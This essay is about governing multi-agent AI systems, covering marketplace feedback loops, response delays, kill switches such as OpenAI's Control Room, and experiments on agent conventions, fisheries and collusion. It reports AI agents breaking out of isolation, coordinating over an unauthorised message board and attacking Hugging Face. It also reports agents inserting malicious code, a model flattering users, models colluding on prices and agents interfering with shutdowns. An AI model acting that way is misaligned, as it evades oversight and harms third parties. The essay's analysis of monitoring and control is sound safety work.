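Two sellers on a marketplace offer the same box of hinges, and 1,000 buyers' agents each order one box an hour. The cheaper seller gets 30 more orders than its rival for every cent of difference in price. The seller with more orders then raises its price, and the other cuts its price. Together these changes move the gap between their prices by one cent for every 12 extra orders.

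If the gap is 10 cents, the cheaper seller gets 300 extra orders and the gap moves by 25 cents. That seller is now 15 cents more expensive than its rival. An hour later the buyers have moved, the sellers have changed their prices again, and the gap is 22.5 cents in the other direction. In general:

next gap = (1 − r) × current gap

Here r is 30 divided by 12, or 2.5, so each hour multiplies the gap by −1.5. The minus sign means the sellers swap places. The gap shrinks if r is between 0 and 2 and grows if it is above 2. In this example, the gap stops growing only when one seller gets all 1,000 orders, and by then it is changing by 83 cents an hour. Every agent has followed its instructions to buy at the lowest price.

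Suppose some buyers split their orders evenly between the sellers regardless of price. If one firm in 1,000 does this, r falls from 2.5 to 2.4975, and the firm gives up some savings without noticeably reducing the swings. If more than a fifth of firms do it, r falls below 2 and the swings die out. No firm has much reason to act alone, but a common rule could work even if most firms ignored it.

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can apply them: the organisation that deploys an agent, the participants through a shared agreement, or whoever runs the common infrastructure. These categories apply to the hinge market as follows.

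| Control | Effect on the swings | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting orders, or switching only for a large saving | Reduces r if enough buyers take part | Each buyer, or all buyers by agreement |
| Limit on hourly price changes | Reduces r; halving the changes gives 1.25 | Each seller, or the marketplace |
| Fee for switching sellers | Stops agents from chasing gaps smaller than the fee | The marketplace |
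| Circuit breaker | Interrupts a large swing, which may restart later | The marketplace |
| Clearance period | Little; mass cancellations could make swings worse | The marketplace, with participants' consent |
| Identifiers and shared monitoring | None directly, but they reveal the pattern and any owner running many agents | The marketplace, using participants' data |

Controls that help with a mistaken purchase can therefore be useless against a price swing. Some useful controls also have side effects, such as a limit on price changes, which would suit sellers who wanted to keep prices high. A competition regulator would therefore have to examine the limit as well as the swings. On the open internet, where no marketplace connects buyers and sellers, nobody is in a position to apply most of the controls in the table. A payment company might be able to charge a switching fee, but only if it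 could recognise the agents and knew which sellers were competing.

### Rules that provoke a response

People will also respond to whatever control the marketplace chooses. If the marketplace charges a fee for each switch, a software company might pool the orders of 100 customers, move them together and pay the fee once. The marketplace would record fewer switches, but the price swings would continue.

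Because of such responses, Paz wants regulators to keep revising their rules. Before acting, they should map who influences whom and simulate likely reactions. They should then introduce a rule provisionally, with a way to withdraw it, and judge it by what happens in the market, not only by how many firms comply.

The main example in Paz's working paper is hypothetical. A regulator sets strict requirements for high-risk hiring software, and employers respond by splitting the software into parts that each fall below the threshold. Every part passes its audit, but the combination still discriminates, and small firms leave because they can't afford to comply. This could happen, but a hypothetical example doesn't show how often it does.

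Some firmer evidence comes from universities. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) uses engineering students' records to argue that rigid course requirements can turn a temporary disruption, such as a teachers' strike, into permanent dropout. It also argues that AI markets have the same general properties, including feedback and strategic adaptation. That is a good reason to look for similar effects in AI markets, but a regulator can't use it to predict how software companies will respond to a particular rule.

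Constant revision has drawbacks too. Firms find it harder to plan, and lobbyists get more chances to weaken a rule. If several rules change at once, nobody can tell which one worked. Polycentric governance helps with this last problem, because three marketplaces can try three different rules and compare the results. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend starting with supervised trials, such as a university campus that lets agents manage its energy use.

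### Enforcement, outsiders and capture

Critics ask who would enforce such governance. Supporters expect marketplaces and payment companies to do most of the enforcement, since they can refuse service without going to court. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers: automated monitors flag suspicious activity, automated adjudicators place temporary holds on accounts or transactions, and people decide the hardest cases. Governments would back these private measures with legal penalties.

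But private enforcers can fail badly. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because a certificate was most useful to the sites with the most to hide. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising certifiers and making them disclose their methods. Ostrom's principle that monitors should answer to users also supports such oversight, since a certifier paid by the firms it certifies has a reason to be lenient.

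A second objection is that the agents most in need of rules will stay outside the scheme. Advocates reply that outsiders would lose business. Web browsers warn users about sites without a secure connection, and agents could similarly refuse to deal with agents that lack certificates. Some of the technology for this exists. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase, according to Reid and colleagues. Governments could go further and ban transactions with unregistered agents.

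This reply works well for agents that want to trade. It does little about an agent with no identifiable operator, or one that breaks into computers and so doesn't need anyone to agree to trade with it. Reid and colleagues advise firms on the open internet to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, and to give their own agents narrow tasks and few tools if they can't establish trust. That limits the damage an outsider can do to a careful firm, but a host or the police would still have to stop the outsider.

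The machinery could also become a point of control. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for a central directory of agents. If every marketplace, bank and website relied on it, whoever ran the directory could exclude an agent from most of the economy by revoking one entry. Large companies have an advantage in building such systems, because a protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Google, which owns DeepMind, has already recruited many large businesses to its protocol for communication between agents.

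A bad standard can be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks. It doesn't verify the routes that networks announce, so in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. A version that verifies routes has spread slowly.

Advocates answer that the infrastructure can be decentralised. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes identifiers that the agent or its owner controls and that no central registry can delete. Several organisations could issue certificates, and an agent could use cryptographic proofs to show that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its whole budget. Governments could also require competing systems to recognise one another's identifiers, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does for some messaging services.

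These measures would help, but the furniture maker could own its agent's identifier and still be unable to buy hinges if suppliers will only trade with agents that a particular company has certified. Control would then pass from the registry to the certifiers that banks and marketplaces trust. Rules about interaction spread power only if there are several such certifiers and a firm rejected by one can realistically turn to another.

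## Whether intervention can act faster than the feedback

An intervention takes time to work, and the feedback that caused the trouble continues in the meantime. Suppose the furniture maker's agent begins ordering far too many hinges. The response has five stages:

1. Detection: somebody notices that the orders are wrong.
2. Attribution: they work out which agent placed the orders and who runs it. The supplier may have only an email address.
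3. Decision: someone with authority chooses a response.
4. Execution: the response reaches the agent and takes effect.
5. Confirmation: someone checks that the activity has ceased, including orders already on their way and any other agents that this one started.

Response time depends mostly on the slowest stage. If detecting a problem takes three days and stopping the system takes an hour, a switch that stops it in a minute would only cut the total from 73 hours to just over 72.

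### What a delay does to a correction

Suppose a marketplace adjusts its fees to keep the number of hinge orders near a target. Let x be the gap between orders and the target, and let d be the age of the marketplace's figures. If the marketplace corrects in proportion to the gap it last saw, then

dx/dt = −k x(t − d)

where k is the strength of the correction. When k is 0.25 a day, the marketplace pushes orders back each day by a quarter of the gap in its figures. If the figures are current, a larger k simply closes the gap sooner. If they are old, the marketplace keeps pushing after the gap has closed, and orders can overshoot the target.

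The swings die out only if kd is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly that value they neither grow nor shrink, so x follows a steady wave, cos(ωt), where ω is the speed of the swings. Putting this wave into the equation gives −ω sin(ωt) on the left and −k cos(ωt − ωd) on the right. The two sides first match when ωd is π/2 and k equals ω, so kd is π/2.

With a four-day delay, the marketplace therefore has to keep k below about 0.39 a day. A stronger correction makes each swing larger than the last, so a marketplace that responds to slow progress by correcting harder can make the problem worse. Even below the limit, old figures make control slow. In this model, the gap eventually shrinks fastest when kd is about 0.37, the strongest correction that doesn't overshoot. With a four-day delay, that means it eventually shrinks by about 63 percent every four days.

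This equation leaves out reinforcing feedback. If the gap also grows by itself at a rate a, the equation becomes

dx/dt = a x(t) − k x(t − d)

A standard result in control theory is that no correction strength k can stabilize this system unless ad is below 1. Since a is 0.69 divided by the doubling time, the delay has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. A four-day delay is therefore too long for anything that doubles in less than about 2.8 days. A marketplace that could forecast the gap four days ahead might do better, but its forecast errors would grow too.

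### How much grows before a stop

Stopping the system avoids these swings because operators don't have to judge how strong the intervention should be, though this holds only if nobody restarts the system too soon. The problem also keeps growing until the stop takes effect. If it doubles every six hours, it will double 16 times in four days and become 65,536 times as large.

| Delay before the stop | Growth by then |
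|---|---|
| 4 days | 65,536 times |
| 2 days | 256 times |
| 1 day | 16 times |
| 1 hour | 1.12 times |
| 35 seconds | 1.001 times |

Stopping growth sooner makes little difference once the stop already arrives well within one doubling time. Cutting the delay from four days to one makes the final size about 4,000 times smaller, but cutting it from an hour to 35 seconds makes it only about 11 percent smaller.

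The calculations for corrections and stops both use invented numbers for illustration. Real growth usually slows as agents run out of computers, money or targets, and some harms don't grow this way at all. Whether a response is fast enough depends on how its delay compares with the speed of the loop it is meant to interrupt. Two incidents at OpenAI show how much that comparison can vary.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

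In April 2025 OpenAI took about four days to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company gave the dates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of watching users' feedback and internal signals, it had concluded that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

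OpenAI had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. It had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse.

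Some expert testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI went ahead. None of its release tests specifically measured flattery. Ratings were also a poor way to detect the problem, because a user who enjoys flattery is unlikely to press thumbs-down.

The four-day delay did little to strengthen the feedback in this case. Ratings change a model only when the developer trains on them, so the model did not become more flattering from day to day. Each extra day exposed more people to the flattery, but the resulting harm grew roughly in proportion to time rather than doubling every few hours.

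The problem was also easy to trace to the update because OpenAI owned the model and knew what it had just changed. It still had the old version, and restored it before publishing a full explanation of the cause on 2 May. A developer can undo a recent update without understanding exactly why it went wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident was much harder to stop. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test agents broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to do well in the test, and no one had told them to attack the company.

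METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to work separately, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

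The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the monitoring it uses for public products would have flagged their behaviour as unsafe. The attack is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary agents would do, but the report shows how long each part of the response took at a well-funded company that controlled the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who acted |
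|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Staff saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | OpenAI |
| 5 July | Staff found a serious compromise and took the affected service offline; cyber tests resumed on 7 July | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI's test agents |
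| By 16 July | Staff detected the intrusion, responded and disclosed it | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Staff detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 20 July | Staff linked the activity to the attack and began containing it | OpenAI, after contacting Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The company disclosed its role | OpenAI |

OpenAI began containment nine days after the intrusion started and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) reports that the agents developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they went from first running code in Hugging Face's systems to having administrator control in less than 13 hours. Nobody has published a doubling time for the attack, and the number of agents depended on how many tests OpenAI was running.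 But a nine-day response is too slow for an attack that can gain administrator control in 13 hours.

The longest delay came from how people interpreted the early signs. On 27 June, responders traced the activity to a hacking test, where suspicious behaviour can look like part of the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication even after 5 July. War on the Rocks says people at OpenAI had seen the message board in May but did not understand it until July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings.

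Some of this criticism benefits from hindsight, because published accounts leave out most of the alerts that turned out to be harmless. Still, a tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack, so it is hard to blame slow equipment. Stopping the test on 27 June may not have prevented the attack, however. OpenAI shut down the affected service on 5 July, and the agents found another way out the day after testing resumed. Stopping a test gives people time to understand a problem, but the problem can return if they restart too soon.

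### Two companies with half the evidence each

Attribution took longer because the evidence was split between two companies. Hugging Face could see the attack but did not know whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI had records of the agents but did not realise what they had done. According to Willison, OpenAI's investigation found some login credentials, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them, which was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were the attackers.

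Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who owned the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Philipp Dubach, drawing on the company's timeline, gives about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. People would have struggled to keep up with that unaided. Safety filters designed to stop attackers also slowed the defenders. Hugging Face told The Record that the filters on leading AI models blocked its staff when they tried to use the models to examine the attack.

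The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, had a similar incident later that month but found it sooner. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in which agents with internet access took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into public software and invented people to argue for it. The behaviour began on 25 July. Security staff received an alert on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

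AISI therefore took up to three days to detect the problem but at most an hour to decide to stop the test and then stop it. Its staff had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so they had relied on general security monitoring. They could stop everything at once because they controlled all the machines and nobody depended on the agents' work. The attempt to insert malicious code failed because a volunteer who maintained the software rejected the code.

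Detection can take far longer than three days when the harm appears outside the developer's systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, lists several cases. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another. These delays cover different stages, so they aren't directly comparable, and Mitiga has an interest in better monitoring. But a faster off-switch would not have shortened any of them much.

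### How fast a halt is now

Detection was much better by the time of OpenAI's next known incident, in September, when an agent in training got past the company's network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to cut off the experiment. Most of the delay now came from deciding what to do and doing it, rather than from detecting the problem.

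On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that reduces the execution stage to at most 35 seconds. It works as follows:

1. A researcher registers each experiment and receives an identification number.
2. The experiment sends that number with every request to a model.
3. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the experiment still has permission.
4. If an engineer or an automatic monitor has ordered a stop, the software refuses the request. Other experiments continue.

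The 35-second delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions to reduce the number of checks. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. It put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly rewrite their experiments, and a switch inside an experiment might fail because of a bug.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives a stop order, so they exclude the time taken to detect a problem and decide to stop the experiment. The experiment's own program may keep running after the stop, though it can't get any more answers from the model. OpenAI has not published independent tests or said how often false alarms have stopped an experiment. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI says it has separate ways to withdraw public models.

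For its most capable models, OpenAI also uses software that looks for signs of trouble in the model's reasoning and can page staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time. Gulf News reports that the 30 minutes start when staff receive the page. On either account, the 35 seconds the switch takes is at most about 2 percent of the time allowed, so OpenAI would gain more from a faster monitor than from a faster switch.

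The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it covers. That is a substantial cost for OpenAI and could be prohibitive for a small company that sells cheap agents.

### What governments advise

On 20 August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that run AI agents with considerable autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will later replace it. The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that stopping the agent's process may not be enough. The operator may also need to block the agent's network access and cut its connection to the servers that run its model.

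The NCSC also wants organisations to make it easy for outsiders to identify their agents, for example by including identifying information in outgoing messages. This could have helped Hugging Face contact OpenAI days earlier if the agents had used connections that carried such information, though an agent that evades its operator's controls may not use those connections. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, which costs almost nothing and means staff are at work to respond.

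The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint guide on 16 October, with ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guide concerns agents that take significant actions without instruction and breach their operator's limits. The guide excludes agents that an attacker has tricked with malicious instructions, although the operator might need to stop them just as quickly.

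NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to decide beforehand when they will shut agents down, including when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting the agents, developers should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The lack of such a rule mattered in July, when OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding a serious compromise.

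The guide is mainly for organisations that train and test powerful agents. These organisations usually control the model, the servers and the agent, as OpenAI and AISI did. The furniture maker would usually have to wait for another company to act. The published stopping times therefore come from easier conditions than those in most of the deployed ecosystem.

### Checking that activity has ceased

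Confirmation is easy to neglect because the problem looks solved once the agent has stopped. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to find out whether it has gone through and whether anyone can still reverse it. Similarly, if an agent has changed a thousand customer records, stopping it prevents further changes but does not undo those already made.

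Homeland Security News Wire recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to every system and are doing nothing. It says organisations should run the drill on agents working as a team. A drill can also measure how long each stage takes, which few companies know before an incident.

Organisations can depend less on confirmation by giving agents credentials that expire. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes a security researcher who recommends them so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If an agent's credentials last 12 hours, anything it does with them that doubles every six hours can double only twice before access ends, even if nobody notices. This works only if renewal requires a fresh decision and the agent has no other means of access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found and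 shared other people's credentials, so putting an expiry date on the agents' own credentials would not have been enough.

### Automatic triggers

Letting a monitor stop the agent without human approval would shorten the decision stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop shared Reid and colleagues' worry about failures that move faster than people can respond. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a monitoring model detected the September incident. If it had been able to order a stop through Control Room, the response could have taken about 16 minutes instead of two and a half hours. OpenAI now lets the monitoring model order a stop in sufficiently serious cases.

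False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and ten of them go seriously wrong. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will raise about 109 alarms, 100 of them false. If each alarm stops a session permanently, the company interrupts about 11 useful sessions for every dangerous one it catches. A laboratory might accept that, but a hospital or a bank might not.

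False alarms do less harm when the automatic response is easy to reverse. In one OpenAI product, a monitor pauses a long-running session and asks the user to look at it, and the user can continue if the alarm was false. This gives quick protection with little disruption, although users who see 11 false alarms for every real one may get used to pressing "continue".

Automatic triggers can also create a fast feedback loop. Suppose ten groups of agents each handle 100 requests a minute, and a monitor stops any group that handles more than 110. A false alarm stops one group, and its 100 requests move to the other nine. Each of those now handles about 111 requests, so the monitor stops them all. One false alarm has shut down every group, possibly within seconds, even though no agent did anything wrong. A limit of 115 would have kept the other nine groups running.

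A different loop appears if software automatically restarts whatever the monitor stops. The restarted agents return to the same conditions, trigger the monitor and are stopped again. Thermostats avoid this kind of rapid cycling by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. Similarly, an AI operator can let machines stop agents but require a person to approve each restart. The loop then can't cycle rapidly, because every restart has to wait for a person.

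Slow restarts don't prevent the shutdown from spreading among the ten groups, because stops alone are enough to spread it. The operator could limit the monitor to stopping one group at a time, but this would have left most of the 700 agents running during the attack on Hugging Face. A better solution is to refuse a stopped group's requests without passing them to the other groups. Control Room does this by rejecting all requests from a stopped experiment, whichever model or server receives them.

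Whether an operator can safely refuse requests depends on who needs the answers. If Control Room fails, the software is designed to refuse every request it covers until the service returns. In a laboratory this wastes researchers' time, but that is acceptable because it ensures that nobody can disable the safeguard by attacking it. If the same rule applied to agents that schedule operations in hospitals, a fault in the safeguard would interrupt patients' care, and an attacker could cause that interruption deliberately. Automatic stops are therefore easiest to justify where work can wait, or where people have a tested way to continue without the agents.

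## How groups of AI agents respond to intervention

In a marketplace full of purchasing agents, buyers and sellers need shared conventions for many small questions that have no right answer, such as whether a quoted price includes delivery. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language-model agents could agree on such a convention without a coordinator, and how many dissenters it would take to change it.

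### Conventions and tipping points

In the main experiment, 24 agents ran on copies of the same model. Software repeatedly paired them at random, and each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five games, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round, while the fourth, Llama 2, took longer.

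Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn a convention. They let the agents choose between only two letters, Q and M, and started each group with a history of using just one of them. They also included some committed agents, which always chose the other letter.

An ordinary agent that meets a committed one loses points, which gives it a reason to try the new letter. If there are few committed agents, its next partners will probably still be using the old letter, so it starts winning with the old letter again, which is balancing feedback. If there are more committed agents, ordinary agents that have tried the new letter begin to meet one another and win with it, which encourages them to keep using it. The group switches to the new letter when this reinforcing feedback becomes stronger than the balancing feedback.

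A few extra committed agents can make a large difference. If one of 24 agents is committed, an ordinary agent has about a 2 percent chance of meeting it at least twice in five games. If five are committed, the chance of at least two meetings with committed agents rises to about 30 percent, even before any other agent has switched.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
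|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With most of the models, M was harder to overturn than Q because groups tended to drift towards it. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose the two letters almost equally often, but all 40 groups that started without a convention settled on M. The bias came from how the agents reacted to particular sequences of wins and losses, so a test of one agent's first choice would have missed it. The zero in the table means Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents.

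An intervention that works above a tipping point may have little effect below it. In a Claude group, five committed agents overturned the convention within the 30 rounds allowed, but four did not. Someone who tried three and saw little change might wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work. The low thresholds also help attackers, since one hostile agent in a group of 48 could sometimes change what all the others did.

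The thresholds are rough because each is based on ten runs, or three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. The letters had no value in themselves, whereas a supplier that profits from leaving delivery out of its prices would have a reason to resist the new convention.

Ashery and colleagues did not remove the committed agents after a group had switched letters, but another of their tests suggests that the result would depend on the model. Claude groups that started with either letter kept using it, so a switch would probably last without the committed agents. Llama 3.1 groups kept M when they started with it but quickly dropped Q, so ten agents that had moved such a group to Q would probably have to stay to keep it there.

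### Laws in a shared fishery

Agents that share a resource face a harder problem, because each can gain by taking more than its share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of this problem. Each run has five agents running the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). Only the most capable models of the time ever sustained the resource, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Communication between the agents was key to their success.

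In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built a fishing simulation in which the agents can pass laws. Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds. The remaining fish double in number before the next round, up to the lake's limit. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and starves if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. After fishing, the agents discuss the situation, write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The simulation then enforces any law that wins a majority. In the comparison runs, the agents can talk but can't pass laws.

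Rehm ran each version 40 times, five times with each of eight models. When the lake held 100 units, the group could safely catch 50 a round and needed only 35. With laws, 30 communities lasted all 12 rounds without starvation, compared with 21 without laws. This is encouraging, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and after a correction for that, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a fifth of the time.

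In the harshest version, the lake's limit falls to 56 units. The group can then safely catch only 28 a round, seven fewer than it needs. Rehm counts a community as surviving if it removes a member by law but nobody starves.

| Condition in the harshest version | Communities that survived, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0 |
| Laws by majority vote | 1 |
| Laws, and one agent can enact them alone | 6 |
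| Laws, and agents reason at length before acting | 11 |
| Laws, and the community starts with 100 units in reserve | 11 |

The agents often proposed a law that could save the group but then rejected it. Across all three versions of the lake, they passed 35 percent of proposed catch limits but only 1.6 percent of laws that would expel a member named on the ballot. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and held repeated votes on different versions of it. It passed 8 percent of the time when a preview named the agent it would expel, and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no one being expelled.

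Letting one agent enact laws on its own removed this obstacle, but it saved only six communities, which is not clearly better than one. This is weak evidence against central control, because the agent in charge knew no more than the others and fished from the same lake.

Ten of the 11 communities saved by the reserve kept all five members, whereas every community saved by longer reasoning had removed at least one. The reserve of 100 units could cover a shortage of seven units a round for more than 14 rounds, enough to feed everyone to the end if the agents fished sustainably and shared it. Yet 29 of the 40 communities still failed, so an outside body can supply enough resources without getting a group to use them well.

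The timing of expulsions may matter too. All seven communities that first expelled a member in the opening three rounds survived, but only one of the six that first did so in round six or later survived. These runs came from several versions of the experiment, and the communities that acted early may already have been healthier.

Adding one sentence to the prompt could raise how often agents voted to approve their own removal from 2.5 percent to 91 percent. Agents may also interfere when someone outside the group orders a removal. Financial Express reports that a September 2026 study of 17 models by Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 percent in controls.

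### Prohibitions and penalties in simulated markets

If hinge suppliers' agents began matching one another's prices, a regulator could tell them to stop or penalise them for continuing. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a simulated market with two firms, each run by a language-model agent.

The firms repeatedly chose how much of several products to sell, and the price of a product fell as they sold more of it. They could make more money by dividing the market, with each leaving some products to the other. Earlier research had found that language-model agents learned to do this without instructions to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used six pairings, three with the same model on both sides and three with different models, and ran each of these conditions 90 times:

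- In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion.
- In the second, their prompts contained a written prohibition.
- In the third, software looked for signs of collusion in the public sales data and applied penalties from a published list. It recorded each action in a permanent log but did not alter the agents' decisions directly.

Without a rule, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. With penalties, severe collusion fell to five runs in 90, or 5.6 percent. The average score on the researchers' collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8, so milder forms probably persisted in some runs.

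This is the strongest result in favour of intervention among these experiments, because the effect is large and appeared in a test that included mixed pairs of models. But the software could see the whole market and knew which agent ran each firm. Both the penalties and the measure of success relied on patterns in market data, so agents could have learned to avoid the patterns that triggered penalties while still keeping some prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were testing a framework they had developed themselves, so independent replication would be particularly useful.

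A regulator might instead try to stop the agents from talking to one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which three to eight agents set prices for the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public price list. This shows that collusion can survive without a private channel. Anthropic doesn't report how often it happened or how high the prices were, so we can't tell whether removing the channel reduced it. A regulator could hardly hide the price list in a real market, because customers need to see prices.

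Anthropic also tried organising groups of agents in different ways. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Some received a general instruction to form teams, others a list of specific teams, and others an appointed chief executive. The form of organisation had little effect, and all the games were bad. Changing the model made a much larger difference to how the agents worked together. Older models often produced conflicting code and abandoned it, while Sonnet 5, one of the newest, could share code and still finish most of its changes. In this case, a provider releasing a new model would have influenced the group more than a manager rewriting its instructions.

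One sentence changed many votes in Rehm's study, while a written prohibition did little in the simulated market. This may be because Rehm's agents were answering a single question, whereas the firms could profit from collusion in round after round. An instruction may affect an isolated choice but lose its influence when the agent keeps seeing that ignoring it is profitable.

### Moltbook

Researchers designed the settings for all of these experiments. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened to the public on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Agents appeared to found a religion, debate their own consciousness and publish manifestos against humanity. Many people took this as evidence that AI agents were organising themselves.

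*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society of more than two million registered agents, with no human users. But security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 people operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate agents' own activity from human direction, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from Moltbook's first two weeks. The software behind most agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Zero means perfectly regular posting.

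Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3 percent as autonomous, with scores below 0.5, and 54.8 percent as influenced by people, with scores above 1. The rest were unclear. The share of autonomous accounts is probably too low, because an agent that wakes on schedule but posts only half the time, at random, will score about 0.7 even if no human intervenes. But a person can schedule regular posts, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent wrote them.

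A security breach then provided a natural experiment. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, and the operators reset every agent's login, so no agent could return until someone reconnected it. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, well above the share among all accounts. This would be expected if people were paying close attention to the accounts with irregular timing.

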